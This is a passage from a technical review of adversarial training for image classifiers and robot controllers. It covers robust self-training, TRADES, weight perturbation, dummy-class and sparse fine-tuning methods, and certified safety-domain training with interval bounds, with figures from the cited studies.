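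The guarantee follows from Pythagoras' theorem. All the constraints are linear equations, and the true weights θ\* satisfy them, because the perturbations never change the correct output. The vector θ̂_rst is the point in this set closest to θ̂_std, so the line joining them meets the set at a right angle, when Σ defines lengths and angles. With L for the standard error,

$$L(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})=L(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})+(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}-\hat\theta_{\text{std}}).$$

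The last term cannot be negative, so a model trained with robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the model that produced its pseudo-labels. Its robust error equals its standard error because attacks change neither its predictions nor the correct outputs.

In the earlier three-feature example, the standard model sets both undetermined weights to zero, so robust self-training gives the corrected weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The error falls from 1 to 0.2, and this drop of 0.8 equals the distance moved from the standard model.

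The guarantee assumes noiseless targets, a linear model that can satisfy every constraint, perturbations that never change the correct output, and enough unlabelled data to determine Σ exactly. The staircase problem has noisy targets and a finite sample, but Raghunathan and colleagues found that 1,000 unlabelled points were still enough to bring the standard error close to that of standard training.

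### What the extra images do on CIFAR-10

Carmon and colleagues reported 89.7% standard accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, under the strongest attack they tried. The usual figures for plain adversarial training are 87.3% and 45.8%. They had eleven times as many images but also used a different robust loss, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra data.

Network size does not explain the improvement. Carmon and colleagues used WRN-28-10, a 28-layer residual network, while the 87.3% comes from a slightly deeper network of the same width that Mądry and colleagues trained. The extra images are the more serious problem. A fair measurement of the accuracy cost should give them to the standard model too, and Raghunathan and colleagues include such a model in their 2020 results:

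| Training method | Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

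The robust accuracies come from a 20-step PGD attack, which is slightly weaker than the one behind the 62.5%.

Without extra images, PGD training lowers standard accuracy by 7.9 points. When the standard and adversarially trained models both use the extra images, the drop is 4.6 points. For TRADES, the drop shrinks from 11.2 points to 6.7. The extra images therefore remove about 40% of the drop for both methods, while robust accuracy rises. This supports the finite-sample explanation for a substantial part of the drop. The rest could also be due to too little data, but these results don't rule out a conflict in the data or a problem with the training method.

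Training on pseudo-labels helps more than only penalising unstable predictions. Carmon and colleagues tried using the extra images without pseudo-labels, only to penalise changes in the network's output. This method reached 83.2% standard accuracy and 56.5% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy was slightly lower than that of TRADES without any extra images. This agrees with the argument for linear regression, in which staying close to the standard model's predictions protects standard accuracy.

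Carmon and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, changing only the data and keeping the network and training settings the same. They used a training method that makes predictions stable under random noise and allows a guarantee against every permitted attack. Adding the unlabelled images raised standard accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7% and guaranteed accuracy at ε = 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%.

SVHN allowed them to measure how much the missing labels matter, because its extra images have true labels that the experimenters can hide. They used a budget of 4/255:

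| Training data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same 604,000, all with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the images rather than their labels. On CIFAR-10, training with 8,000 true labels and 500,000 unlabelled images gave higher robust accuracy than adversarial training on all 50,000 labelled images. Two popular augmentation methods, which cut out patches or apply learned combinations of distortions, gave essentially no improvement when Carmon and colleagues added them to robust training on labelled data alone.

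The benefit depends on finding relevant images. Robust self-training still helped when half the unlabelled images were random pictures from Tiny Images, but in theory, irrelevant images increase the amount of relevant data needed. Returns also diminished, with the first 100,000 unlabelled images giving roughly half the robustness gain of all 500,000, although Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning difficulties make this trend hard to judge.

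Raghunathan and colleagues also varied the number of labels. Robust self-training improved on plain adversarial training at every sample size, and the gain in percentage points was about three times as large with little labelled data as with a lot. With few labels, it also had lower error on unperturbed images than standard training did. That comparison again gives self-training an advantage, because the standard model was not trained on the unlabelled images.

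Some kinds of robust training do not lower standard accuracy, even without extra data. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8%, and increased robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%. Photographs of the same object often differ by a small rotation, so this training also helps the network classify unchanged images.

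### Generated images and larger networks

A generative model can supply training images without an outside collection. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, to turn random noise step by step into millions of images. A large network trained with these images reached 93.25% standard accuracy and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A WRN-28-10, the network Carmon and colleagues had used, reached 92.44% and 67.31%, so the improvement over robust self-training does not depend on a larger network.

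A diffusion model fitted to 50,000 images can still add to them, because its inductive bias affects how it fills the gaps between training examples, and that bias may suit photographs better than the bias of an adversarially trained classifier. The classifier then learns from the generated images where it would otherwise have had to extrapolate.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness changes with network size, the amount of data and the quality of generated images. They used the resulting formulas to divide computation more efficiently between the network and its data, and reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly and level off near 90%. This forecast does not show where the loss of standard accuracy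 would level off.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison of RobustBench entries has 93.6% standard accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier at 99.5%. The gap has narrowed from 7.9 points in 2019, but the most robust model now makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unchanged images as the best ordinary one, up from less than three times as many. The two models also differ in architecture and training data. Among models with matched architectures, Bunzel still finds an average gap of about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and slightly more on ImageNet.

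Computation limits how much data researchers can test. With seven-step PGD, a single pass through 550,000 images takes 88 times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the 50,000 labelled ones, and using millions of generated images multiplies that further. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that it is impractical to improve greatly on their result through scaling alone.

Some attacked images may also have the wrong label. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy under attack would level off near 90% too. They attribute this to attacks that change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. The study was small, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a change of 8 colour steps can matter more there than in a large photograph. But if the estimate is roughly right, some 8/255 perturbations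 on CIFAR-10 are not consistent, because they change the correct label. Adversarial training then trains the network to give the original label for an image that now shows something else, and more data would add more of these wrong targets.

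## Training objectives that balance the two kinds of accuracy

More images reduce the drop in standard accuracy, but they are expensive to collect and train on. Many researchers have instead changed the loss that training minimises. Much of this work builds on TRADES, the robust loss that Carmon and colleagues used in their self-training. Zhang and colleagues derived TRADES by splitting robust error into two parts.

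### Two ways for an attack to succeed

Clarysse and colleagues' bound, standard error plus susceptibility, counts an input twice if the classifier gets it wrong and an attack can also change the answer. Zhang and colleagues count each input once. Their second part, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can flip. These inputs all lie within ε of the decision boundary. The two parts then add up exactly:

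$$\underbrace{R_{\text{rob}}}_{\text{robust error}}=\underbrace{R_{\text{nat}}}_{\text{natural (standard) error}}+\underbrace{R_{\text{bdy}}}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

For the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2019 table of Raghunathan and colleagues, the errors in percent are:

| | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 4.8 | 91.7 | 96.5 |
| Adversarial training | 12.7 | 41.5 | 54.2 |

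Adversarial training removed 50.2 points of boundary error and added 7.9 points of standard error.

The identity allows both errors to be zero, so it does not show that they conflict. In the Tsipras model with p = 1, for example, a classifier that uses only the first feature makes no errors of either kind. But with the alternating intervals of Zhang and colleagues, every classifier makes errors of at least one kind.

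### Building the TRADES loss

Gradient descent can't minimise either error directly, because the number of mistakes stays the same under most small changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues replace each error with a smooth quantity that is at least as large. With two classes, the classifier gives each input x a score f(x), and the sign of the score gives the predicted class. Let φ be a loss that is at least 1 when its argument is zero or negative and falls as the argument grows.

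1. When the classifier is wrong, f(x)y is negative, so φ(f(x)y) is at least 1. Its average is therefore at least the standard error.
2. When a change from x to x′ flips the answer, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs. Their product is negative, so φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is at least 1. Taking the worst permitted x′ and averaging gives at least the boundary error. Dividing by a positive λ does not change the sign, so this holds for any λ.

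Adding the two gives the training objective:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb E\Big[\phi\big(f(x)y\big)+\max_{x'\in\mathbb B(x,\varepsilon)}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where 𝔹(x, ε) contains every permitted version of x. For problems with more than two classes, the usual version has the cross-entropy loss (CE) as its first term. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. With p(x) for the network's probabilities, the objective becomes

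$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{x'\in\mathbb B(x,\varepsilon)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big].$$

Ordinary adversarial training compares the prediction on the attacked image with the label, while TRADES compares it with the prediction on the unchanged image. If the network classifies a cat as a dog, the second term therefore pushes it to classify the attacked cat as a dog too, and only the first term pushes it towards the right answer. The divergence between the two predictions is zero at the unchanged image, and so is its gradient, so TRADES adds a little random noise before the attack's first step.

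When λ is very large, the second term almost disappears and TRADES becomes standard training. When λ is very small, the second term dominates. A network can make that term zero by giving every input the same output, which gives 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. If training could find a predictor that is both accurate and robust, both terms would be close to zero and the choice of λ between these extremes would hardly matter.

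On CIFAR-10 it matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an eighteen-layer network, with a budget of 0.031, which is almost exactly 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD:

| Weight 1/λ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 0.6 | 87.50% | 43.37% |
| 0.8 | 87.11% | 44.17% |
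| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 increases robust accuracy by 11.2 points and lowers standard accuracy by 1.8. Raising it from 4 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowers standard accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, standard accuracy falls only from 99.41% to 99.16% over the whole range of weights.

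These results show a trade-off among the networks that TRADES finds, but not its cause.

### When TRADES looks more robust than it is

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that two runs with identical settings can differ greatly in robustness. They trained on CIFAR-100 with a weight of 3 and changed only the random seed:

| | Standard accuracy | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
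|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable run | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable run | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable run looks better on both measures when tested only with PGD, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is about half that of the stable run. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, tries random changes and never uses the gradient. When it causes many more errors than PGD, the reason is probably gradient masking, in which the loss around each image is so uneven that following the gradient rarely leads to the worst perturbation.

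Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable when its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. At a learning rate of 0.1, all 30 runs with a weight of 1 were unstable, as were 17 of 30 with a weight of 3 and one of 30 with a weight of 6. Smaller batches made instability more common. During unstable periods, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on unchanged ones, a warning sign that also appears when FGSM training fails.

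A researcher who wants higher standard accuracy will try low weights, where the problem is most common. Zhang and colleagues measured their CIFAR-10 results with PGD, so the robust accuracies at low weights may be too high, though the problem was less common on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

### Stopping early and perturbing the weights

On a 34-layer wide residual network, TRADES with a weight of 6 reached 84.92% standard accuracy and 56.61% under 20-step PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% standard accuracy and 47.04% under the same attack, so TRADES gained 9.6 points of robust accuracy. The gain is only 0.9 points in the more recent comparison in *Robust Alignment*, which uses a 28-layer wide network and AutoAttack. Plain adversarial training gets 87.49% standard and 50.96% robust accuracy, and TRADES gets 85.35% and 51.88%.

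The stronger attack helps explain why the figure for TRADES fell, but it can't explain why plain adversarial training improved. One likely reason for the improvement is that the newer comparison uses the version of the network from the point in training when accuracy under ten-step PGD was highest.

This choice matters because robust test accuracy often peaks and then declines as training continues, as Rice, Wong and Kolter documented in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). The peak typically comes soon after the first cut in the learning rate. After that, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls, because the network increasingly fits the attacked versions of particular training images in ways that do not carry over to new ones.

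Early stopping uses the network saved before most of this decline in robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that it gave plain adversarial training about as much robust accuracy as the newer methods of the time, including TRADES. Standard accuracy often continues to rise after robust accuracy peaks, so early stopping can leave it slightly lower. Locating the peak requires separate validation images, because using the test images would inflate the result.

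Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, acts during training instead. Each update has three stages:

1. Find the worst permitted change to each image in the batch, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Keep those images fixed and move the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss. The limit for each layer is a small fraction of the size of its weights.
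3. Compute the gradient at the moved weights, but apply the update to the original ones.

AWP favours weights whose loss stays low when they change a little. Suppose one setting of the weights has a loss of 0.1 that jumps to 0.9 after that small change, while another has a loss of 0.2 that rises only to 0.3. Ordinary training leads to the first setting and AWP to the second. A network that has fitted individual attacked images through finely tuned weights is likely to resemble the first setting, so AWP discourages that kind of fit.

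AWP mostly shifts the balance between standard and robust accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 comparison in *Robust Alignment*, averaging the weights during adversarial training gives 83.50% standard accuracy and 49.89% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its standard accuracy is 2.4 points higher than AWP's on the same kind of network, with almost the same robustness, and averaging adds very little computation.

### Conflicting gradients

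Changing a single number in TRADES can raise either standard or robust accuracy while lowering the other, so a new method counts as reducing the trade-off only if it improves both on the same network. The evaluation must also use an attack suited to the defence.

Some methods are based on the view that standard accuracy falls because the gradients of the standard and adversarial losses push the model's weights in different directions. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* that this conflict makes a fixed weighted average of the two losses give a poor balance, and that the conflict grows with the attack budget. Their method adjusts the weighting according to the conflict.

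An example with two model parameters shows why this could help. Suppose the gradient of the standard loss is (1, 0) and the gradient of the adversarial loss is (−3, 4). Their average is (−1, 2), and a small step against it lowers the adversarial loss but raises the standard loss. If the standard gradient gets 80% of the weight, the weighted average is (0.2, 0.8), and a small step against it lowers both losses.

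Invariance regularisation, which trains a network to represent an image and its attacked copy in the same way, can create a similar conflict. To address this, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (ICLR 2025) pull the representation of the attacked image towards that of the unchanged image but not the reverse, so that the attacked image does not distort what the network has learned from the unchanged one.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, avoid adding the gradients at all. Their method trains two copies of the same network:

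1. The first copy trains on attacked images and the second on unchanged ones. Each can have its own optimiser and learning rate.
2. After every step, a third set of weights moves slightly towards a weighted average of the two copies, keeping 99.9% of its previous value.
3. Once training is well under way, both copies periodically restart from this third set, which stops them from drifting too far apart.
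4. The third set becomes the finished network.

The mixing weight in the second step again lets the user favour one kind of accuracy over the other. The method also includes weight averaging, which already performs well with plain adversarial training, so a fair test of separate training has to use weight averaging in the baseline too.

Conflicting gradients may be a symptom of the trade-off rather than its cause. Once training has minimised a weighted sum of two losses, the weighted gradients add up to zero, so they point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. This happens whether the trade-off comes from the data, the model class or a small sample. Better weighting can improve the path training takes, but it can't remove a conflict that remains at the best solution.

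### Images near the decision boundary

*Robust Alignment* attributes part of the drop in standard accuracy to training images close to the decision boundary. Its main experiment trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It identified images that the network classified correctly but could misclassify after a perturbation of at most a tenth of that budget. Using much smaller perturbations on these images during training hardly changed robust accuracy, and a well-chosen small size raised standard accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on the other images greatly reduced robust accuracy.

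The resulting method, RAAT, changes adversarial training in two ways. It attacks images near the boundary with only a fixed fraction of the budget. It also makes two randomly altered copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the attacked copies into one image. The network's prediction on the blend should match the same blend of its predictions on the two unattacked copies. If it gives "cat" a probability of 90% on one unattacked copy and 70% on the other, it should give 80% on an equal blend of the attacked copies.

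These are averages of three runs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at 8/255. Cons-AT is an earlier method that trains a model to make similar predictions on two attacked copies of an image, and RAAT++ is RAAT with a different loss.

| Method | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
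| RAAT++ | 79.70% | 47.50% |

RAAT improves both kinds of accuracy over plain adversarial training, by 0.8 and 1.2 points. But Cons-AT already achieves most of that gain, and the remaining 0.2 to 0.3 points are about as large as the variation between runs. Weaker attacks make RAAT look better, with a gain of 2.7 points under ten-step PGD. RAAT++ loses 3.2 points of standard accuracy to gain 0.8 points of robustness, so it only shifts the balance between the two.

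On CIFAR-100, RAAT raises standard accuracy from 56.56% to 58.53%, the same as Cons-AT, and robust accuracy from 25.02% to 25.65%. On CIFAR-10 with the 28-layer wide network, it raises robust accuracy by 0.8 points but standard accuracy only from 87.49% to 87.54%, so it recovers almost none of the several points lost to adversarial training.

The gains over methods that average their weights are also small. ReBAT, one such method, reaches 82.09% standard accuracy and 50.72% accuracy under AutoAttack on a close variant of ResNet-18. Adding RAAT raises these to 82.76% and 51.65%. RPAT, a 2025 ICCV method that targets examples the network has already learned too well, reaches 82.27% and 50.75%. Plain weight averaging has higher standard accuracy than all three.

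### Extra labels for attacked images

Adversarial training normally requires an attacked image of a cat to keep the original's label. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, argue that this requirement is too rigid. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four methods and found that for over 80% of test images, the attack either failed against all four networks or succeeded against all four. The attack succeeded against all four on up to 40% of images.

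This overlap is weak evidence against the labels. All four networks had the same architecture and training data, so they could easily share weaknesses for other reasons.

Their method, DUCAT, gives every class a partner, or dummy class:

1. The network gets twenty outputs for the ten classes, such as "cat" and "dummy cat".
2. For an unchanged cat, the training target puts most of the probability on "cat" and the rest on "dummy cat". For an attacked cat, most of it goes on "dummy cat".
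3. At test time, a final step outside the network turns "dummy cat" back into "cat".

With ResNet-18 at 8/255, adding DUCAT to PGD training appeared to raise standard accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. No other method here improves both by nearly as much. But an experiment in the same paper already gave reason for caution. When the targets put all the probability on one class or the other, accuracy was very high under the PGD attack used in training but collapsed under AutoAttack.

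Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, tested the DUCAT networks with an attack designed for dummy classes. AutoAttack looks for any label other than "cat", so it can settle on "dummy cat", which the final step then turns back into the right answer. The new attack looks for perturbations that leave the final answer wrong:

| Network | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack | Attack designed for dummy classes |
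|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD with DUCAT | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, Cons-AT with DUCAT | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD with DUCAT | 70.71% | 25.20% | 10.55% |

The 29.52% is well below the 46.74% that plain adversarial training achieves under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues say that keeping the final step outside the network makes attacks harder in practice. That may be true when attackers don't know about the step, but robust accuracy depends on the worst permitted change to the input.

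DUCAT therefore trades robustness for standard accuracy. Its balance is not obviously better than that of TRADES at a low weight. With a weight of 0.2, TRADES had 89.56% standard accuracy and 37.71% robust accuracy on the same architecture, although PGD may overstate robust accuracy.

### Fine-tuning a pre-trained network

Starting from a pre-trained network does not prevent the loss of standard accuracy either. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* used ViT-B, an image transformer with 85 million weights, pre-trained on ImageNet. Before adversarial training, its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.26% on standard images and 0% under attack. Adversarial training of all the weights at 8/255 lowered standard accuracy to 85.04%, a loss of 11.2 points.

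Perhaps adversarial training changes many weights unnecessarily and damages what the network already knew. The paper's method, SAFT, tries to avoid this by changing only the weights that matter most for robustness:

1. Run adversarial training for one pass through the data and add up the size of each weight's gradient.
2. Select the 5% of weights with the largest totals, considering only the main matrices of the transformer. For ViT-B, this is 3.1 million weights, or 3.6% of the whole network.
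3. Continue adversarial training for 40 passes, updating only the selected weights.

The paper compares SAFT with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices:

| Training of ViT-B on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, all weights | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| PGD, LoRA | 79.51% | 38.63% |
| PGD, SAFT | 82.55% | 41.61% |
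| TRADES, all weights | 86.24% | 41.38% |
| TRADES, SAFT | 87.00% | 41.04% |

Under PGD training, SAFT beats LoRA by about 3 points on both standard accuracy and robustness. Compared with full fine-tuning, SAFT loses 2.5 points of standard accuracy and gains 0.5 points of robustness with PGD. With TRADES, it instead gains standard accuracy and loses robustness, by smaller amounts. On two other transformers, ViT-S and Swin-B, SAFT with PGD scores nearly 5 points lower than full fine-tuning on standard accuracy and 2 to 3 points lower on robustness.

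In the PGD experiments, standard accuracy rose with the share of weights selected for training, from 81.51% at 1% to 82.66% at 7% and 85.04% when all of them could change. If unnecessary weight changes caused most of the accuracy loss, freezing 96% of the network should have reduced that loss. The pattern suggests that many weights must be free to change for the network to stay accurate while becoming robust.

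The selected weights affect standard accuracy as well as robustness. Setting them to zero in a fully fine-tuned network reduced accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.60% to 3.70% and standard accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Removing a random 5% of weights lowered each by only 3 to 4 points. Robustness and standard accuracy therefore depend on many of the same weights, which makes it hard to improve one by training a separate part of the network.

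## How adversarial training changes the errors of a robot controller

When an image classifier gets one test photograph wrong, the mistake doesn't affect how it classifies the next photograph. A robot controller runs in a closed loop, so each decision moves the robot and changes what its sensors detect next. Two controllers with the same accuracy can therefore behave very differently, and a small loss of standard accuracy may be harmless or cause a crash.

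### Why average accuracy can mislead

TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots* (2021) illustrates the problem with two networks that are each wrong 5% of the time. At ten decisions a second, both make 30 mistakes a minute. If one network's mistakes are evenly spaced, the car has 19 correct decisions after each one to recover. If the other network makes all 30 in a row, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres under wrong commands. Mathias Lechner, who led the main study of adversarial training on a physical robot, adds in the same article that the kind of mistake also matters. A car that mistakes a truck for a pedestrian may react much worse than one that mistakes it for another car, but each counts as one error when accuracy is measured.

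*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared how well networks steered a simulated car with their prediction errors on recorded drives. Networks with the same prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports that, across the 45 models tested, the correlation with successful driving was only 0.39 for mean squared error and over 0.6 for mean absolute error. Both measures ignore the order and direction of the errors. Steering errors of +1°, −1°, +1° and −1° largely cancel out, while four errors of +1° all push the car the same way, yet the two sequences score the same on both measures.

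The gap is still large in recent driving models. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested four models on junction turns. When the models only planned from frames that a human driver had recorded, 86% to 95% of their plans succeeded. When they drove the car themselves, they passed 9% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. One model's plans strayed more than about half a metre from the human path on 2% to 3% of recorded frames inside junctions, but on 12% of frames when it drove, because its own errors took it to positions the human driver had never visited.

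Small errors at the wrong moment could cause failure. Gao and colleagues reran turns that a model had passed, but rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction. Rotation in the more harmful direction made three models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused only one failure in 176 runs. These tests involved no attacker, so they show only how poorly accuracy on recorded data can predict driving.

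### Transient, systematic and conditional errors

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, asked where a controller makes the extra errors that come with adversarial training. They distinguish three kinds, using a threshold η for how much loss is tolerable:

- A **transient error** is a single input with a loss above η, while all other inputs close to it have a loss below η. A self-driving car that misses the vehicle ahead in one of the 30 frames it processes each second makes a transient error.
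- A **systematic error** is a loss above η on every input. A walking robot that takes every step too short has one.
- A **conditional error** is a set of inputs whose average loss is above η, while the average over all other inputs is below it. A car that drives well by day but leaves the road at night makes a conditional error.

The harm from an error depends on how the robot uses the output. A car can average its detections over several frames, so one missed detection has little effect. But a robot arm may drop a heavy object if it wrongly judges, even once, that the space below it is empty. Both examples come from Lechner's doctoral thesis, *Learning Verifiable Representations* (2022).

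The original definition of a transient error is too narrow for most networks, because an input almost identical to a misread one is usually misread too, and then neither counts as transient. The revised definition ignores the inputs closest to the error and requires a low loss only at inputs somewhat farther away.

For systematic errors, Lechner replaces the threshold with a ratio, the average loss divided by the largest loss. Four inputs with losses of 0.5 each give a ratio of 1. Losses of 0, 0, 0 and 2 have the same average but give a ratio of 0.25. The ratio measures only how evenly the loss is spread, so a nearly perfect network with the same tiny loss on every input also has a ratio of 1.

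The definition of a conditional error is very broad. A network meets it whenever its loss varies between inputs, because the set can be the inputs with above-average loss and η can be the average loss. Knowing that a network makes conditional errors is therefore not very informative. The important facts for a robot are which inputs are affected and how badly.

### From small perturbations to safety rules

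Ordinary adversarial training protects a small neighbourhood around each training input. A robot may need a rule that covers many more inputs, such as never driving forward when something is directly in front of it. Lechner and colleagues therefore let the trainer specify any set of inputs Dᵢ, called a safety domain, together with the output zᵢ that the network should give throughout that set. Safety-domain training minimises

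$$\min_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\max_{\tilde x\in D_i}L\big(z_i,f_\theta(\tilde x)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on n training examples. The second, weighted by λ, averages the worst loss in each of the k safety domains. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case without the first term, in which each training example has its own domain, containing all permitted changes to that example, and the original label remains the target.

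The robot in the study had a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object in 541 directions. Lechner and colleagues defined four levels of safety for the network that turned these distances into motor commands:

| Safety level | Scans for which the network must not command forward motion |
|---|---|
| 0 | None (standard training) |
| 1 | Three neighbouring readings of at most 20 cm, all others anywhere from 0 to 3 m |
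| 2 | One reading of at most 20 cm, all others anywhere from 0 to 3 m |
| 3 | One reading of at most 20 cm, all others anywhere from 0 to 4 m |

Levels 1 to 3 each have 240 domains, one for each position of the close reading in the middle part of the scan. Each level includes all the scans covered by the previous one. These domains are far larger than the neighbourhoods in image experiments. At level 2, 540 readings can vary independently over a range of 3 metres, so most scans in a domain do not look like any real room.

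### Bounding the worst case with intervals

A gradient attack such as PGD can search a safety domain for the worst input but may miss it. Certified training instead minimises a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so if the bound is low, no input in the domain can have a high loss. Lechner and colleagues computed this bound for the LiDAR network with interval bound propagation. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues had made this method practical for large networks in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018).

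The method replaces each input value with an interval and carries the intervals through the network, layer by layer. Write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns them into

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An activation function that never decreases, such as a ReLU, can simply be applied to both ends of each interval.

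Take a toy controller with two distance readings. The first, x₁, is between 0 and 0.2 m, and the second, x₂, is between 0 and 3 m. The centres are 0.1 and 1.5, and the radii are also 0.1 and 1.5. One layer computes a score for each of two commands, and the robot follows the command with the higher score:

$$\text{forward}=2x_1+0.5x_2-2,\qquad \text{stay}=-x_1+0.5x_2+0.5.$$

1. The forward score has centre 0.2 + 0.75 − 2 = −1.05 and radius 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95, so it lies between −2.0 and −0.1.
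2. The stay score has centre −0.1 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.15 and radius 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.85, so it lies between 0.3 and 2.0.
3. The highest possible forward score, −0.1, is below the lowest possible stay score, 0.3. The robot therefore stays put for every pair of readings in the domain.

During training, the method computes the loss as if the wrong command had its highest score and the right command its lowest. With the usual cross-entropy, this gives an upper bound of about 0.51 on the loss.

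The bound is loose because it combines the highest forward score, which occurs when x₂ is 3, with the lowest stay score, which occurs when x₂ is 0, and a single reading cannot have both values. Subtracting the scores before bounding them cancels x₂ and shows that the stay score is at least 1.9 higher than the forward score everywhere in the domain, so the true worst-case loss is only 0.14.

If x₂ can go up to 4 m, as at safety level 3, the highest forward score rises to 0.4. The lowest stay score is still 0.3, so the intervals overlap and the proof fails. The controller is no less safe, since x₂ still cancels out. But training on the bound would keep changing its weights to separate the intervals, which might lower its accuracy.

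Gowal and colleagues avoid this problem in the last layer by working directly with the difference between scores, although intervals in earlier layers can still be too wide. They found that networks adapt during training so that the bounds become much tighter, but only with a schedule that starts with very small input intervals and widens them slowly. The training algorithm that Lechner and colleagues give in their paper has no such schedule.

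### What the theorem proves

Lechner and colleagues support their claim about conditional errors with a theorem, their Theorem 1. Let D be the union of all safety domains. For a network that comes out of their training algorithm, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb E\big[L\mid x\in D\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[L\mid x\notin D\big].$$

In words, the expected loss is no higher inside the safety domains than outside them. The proof relies on a threshold δ for the worst loss in any domain:

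1. Inside a domain, the loss on any input is at most the worst loss, which training has brought down to δ.
2. Outside the domains, the expected loss is at least the average training loss, which is at least δ.

The second step assumes that a network does no better on new data than on its training data. The theorem also assumes that if a training example lies in a domain, its label does not contradict that domain's rule.

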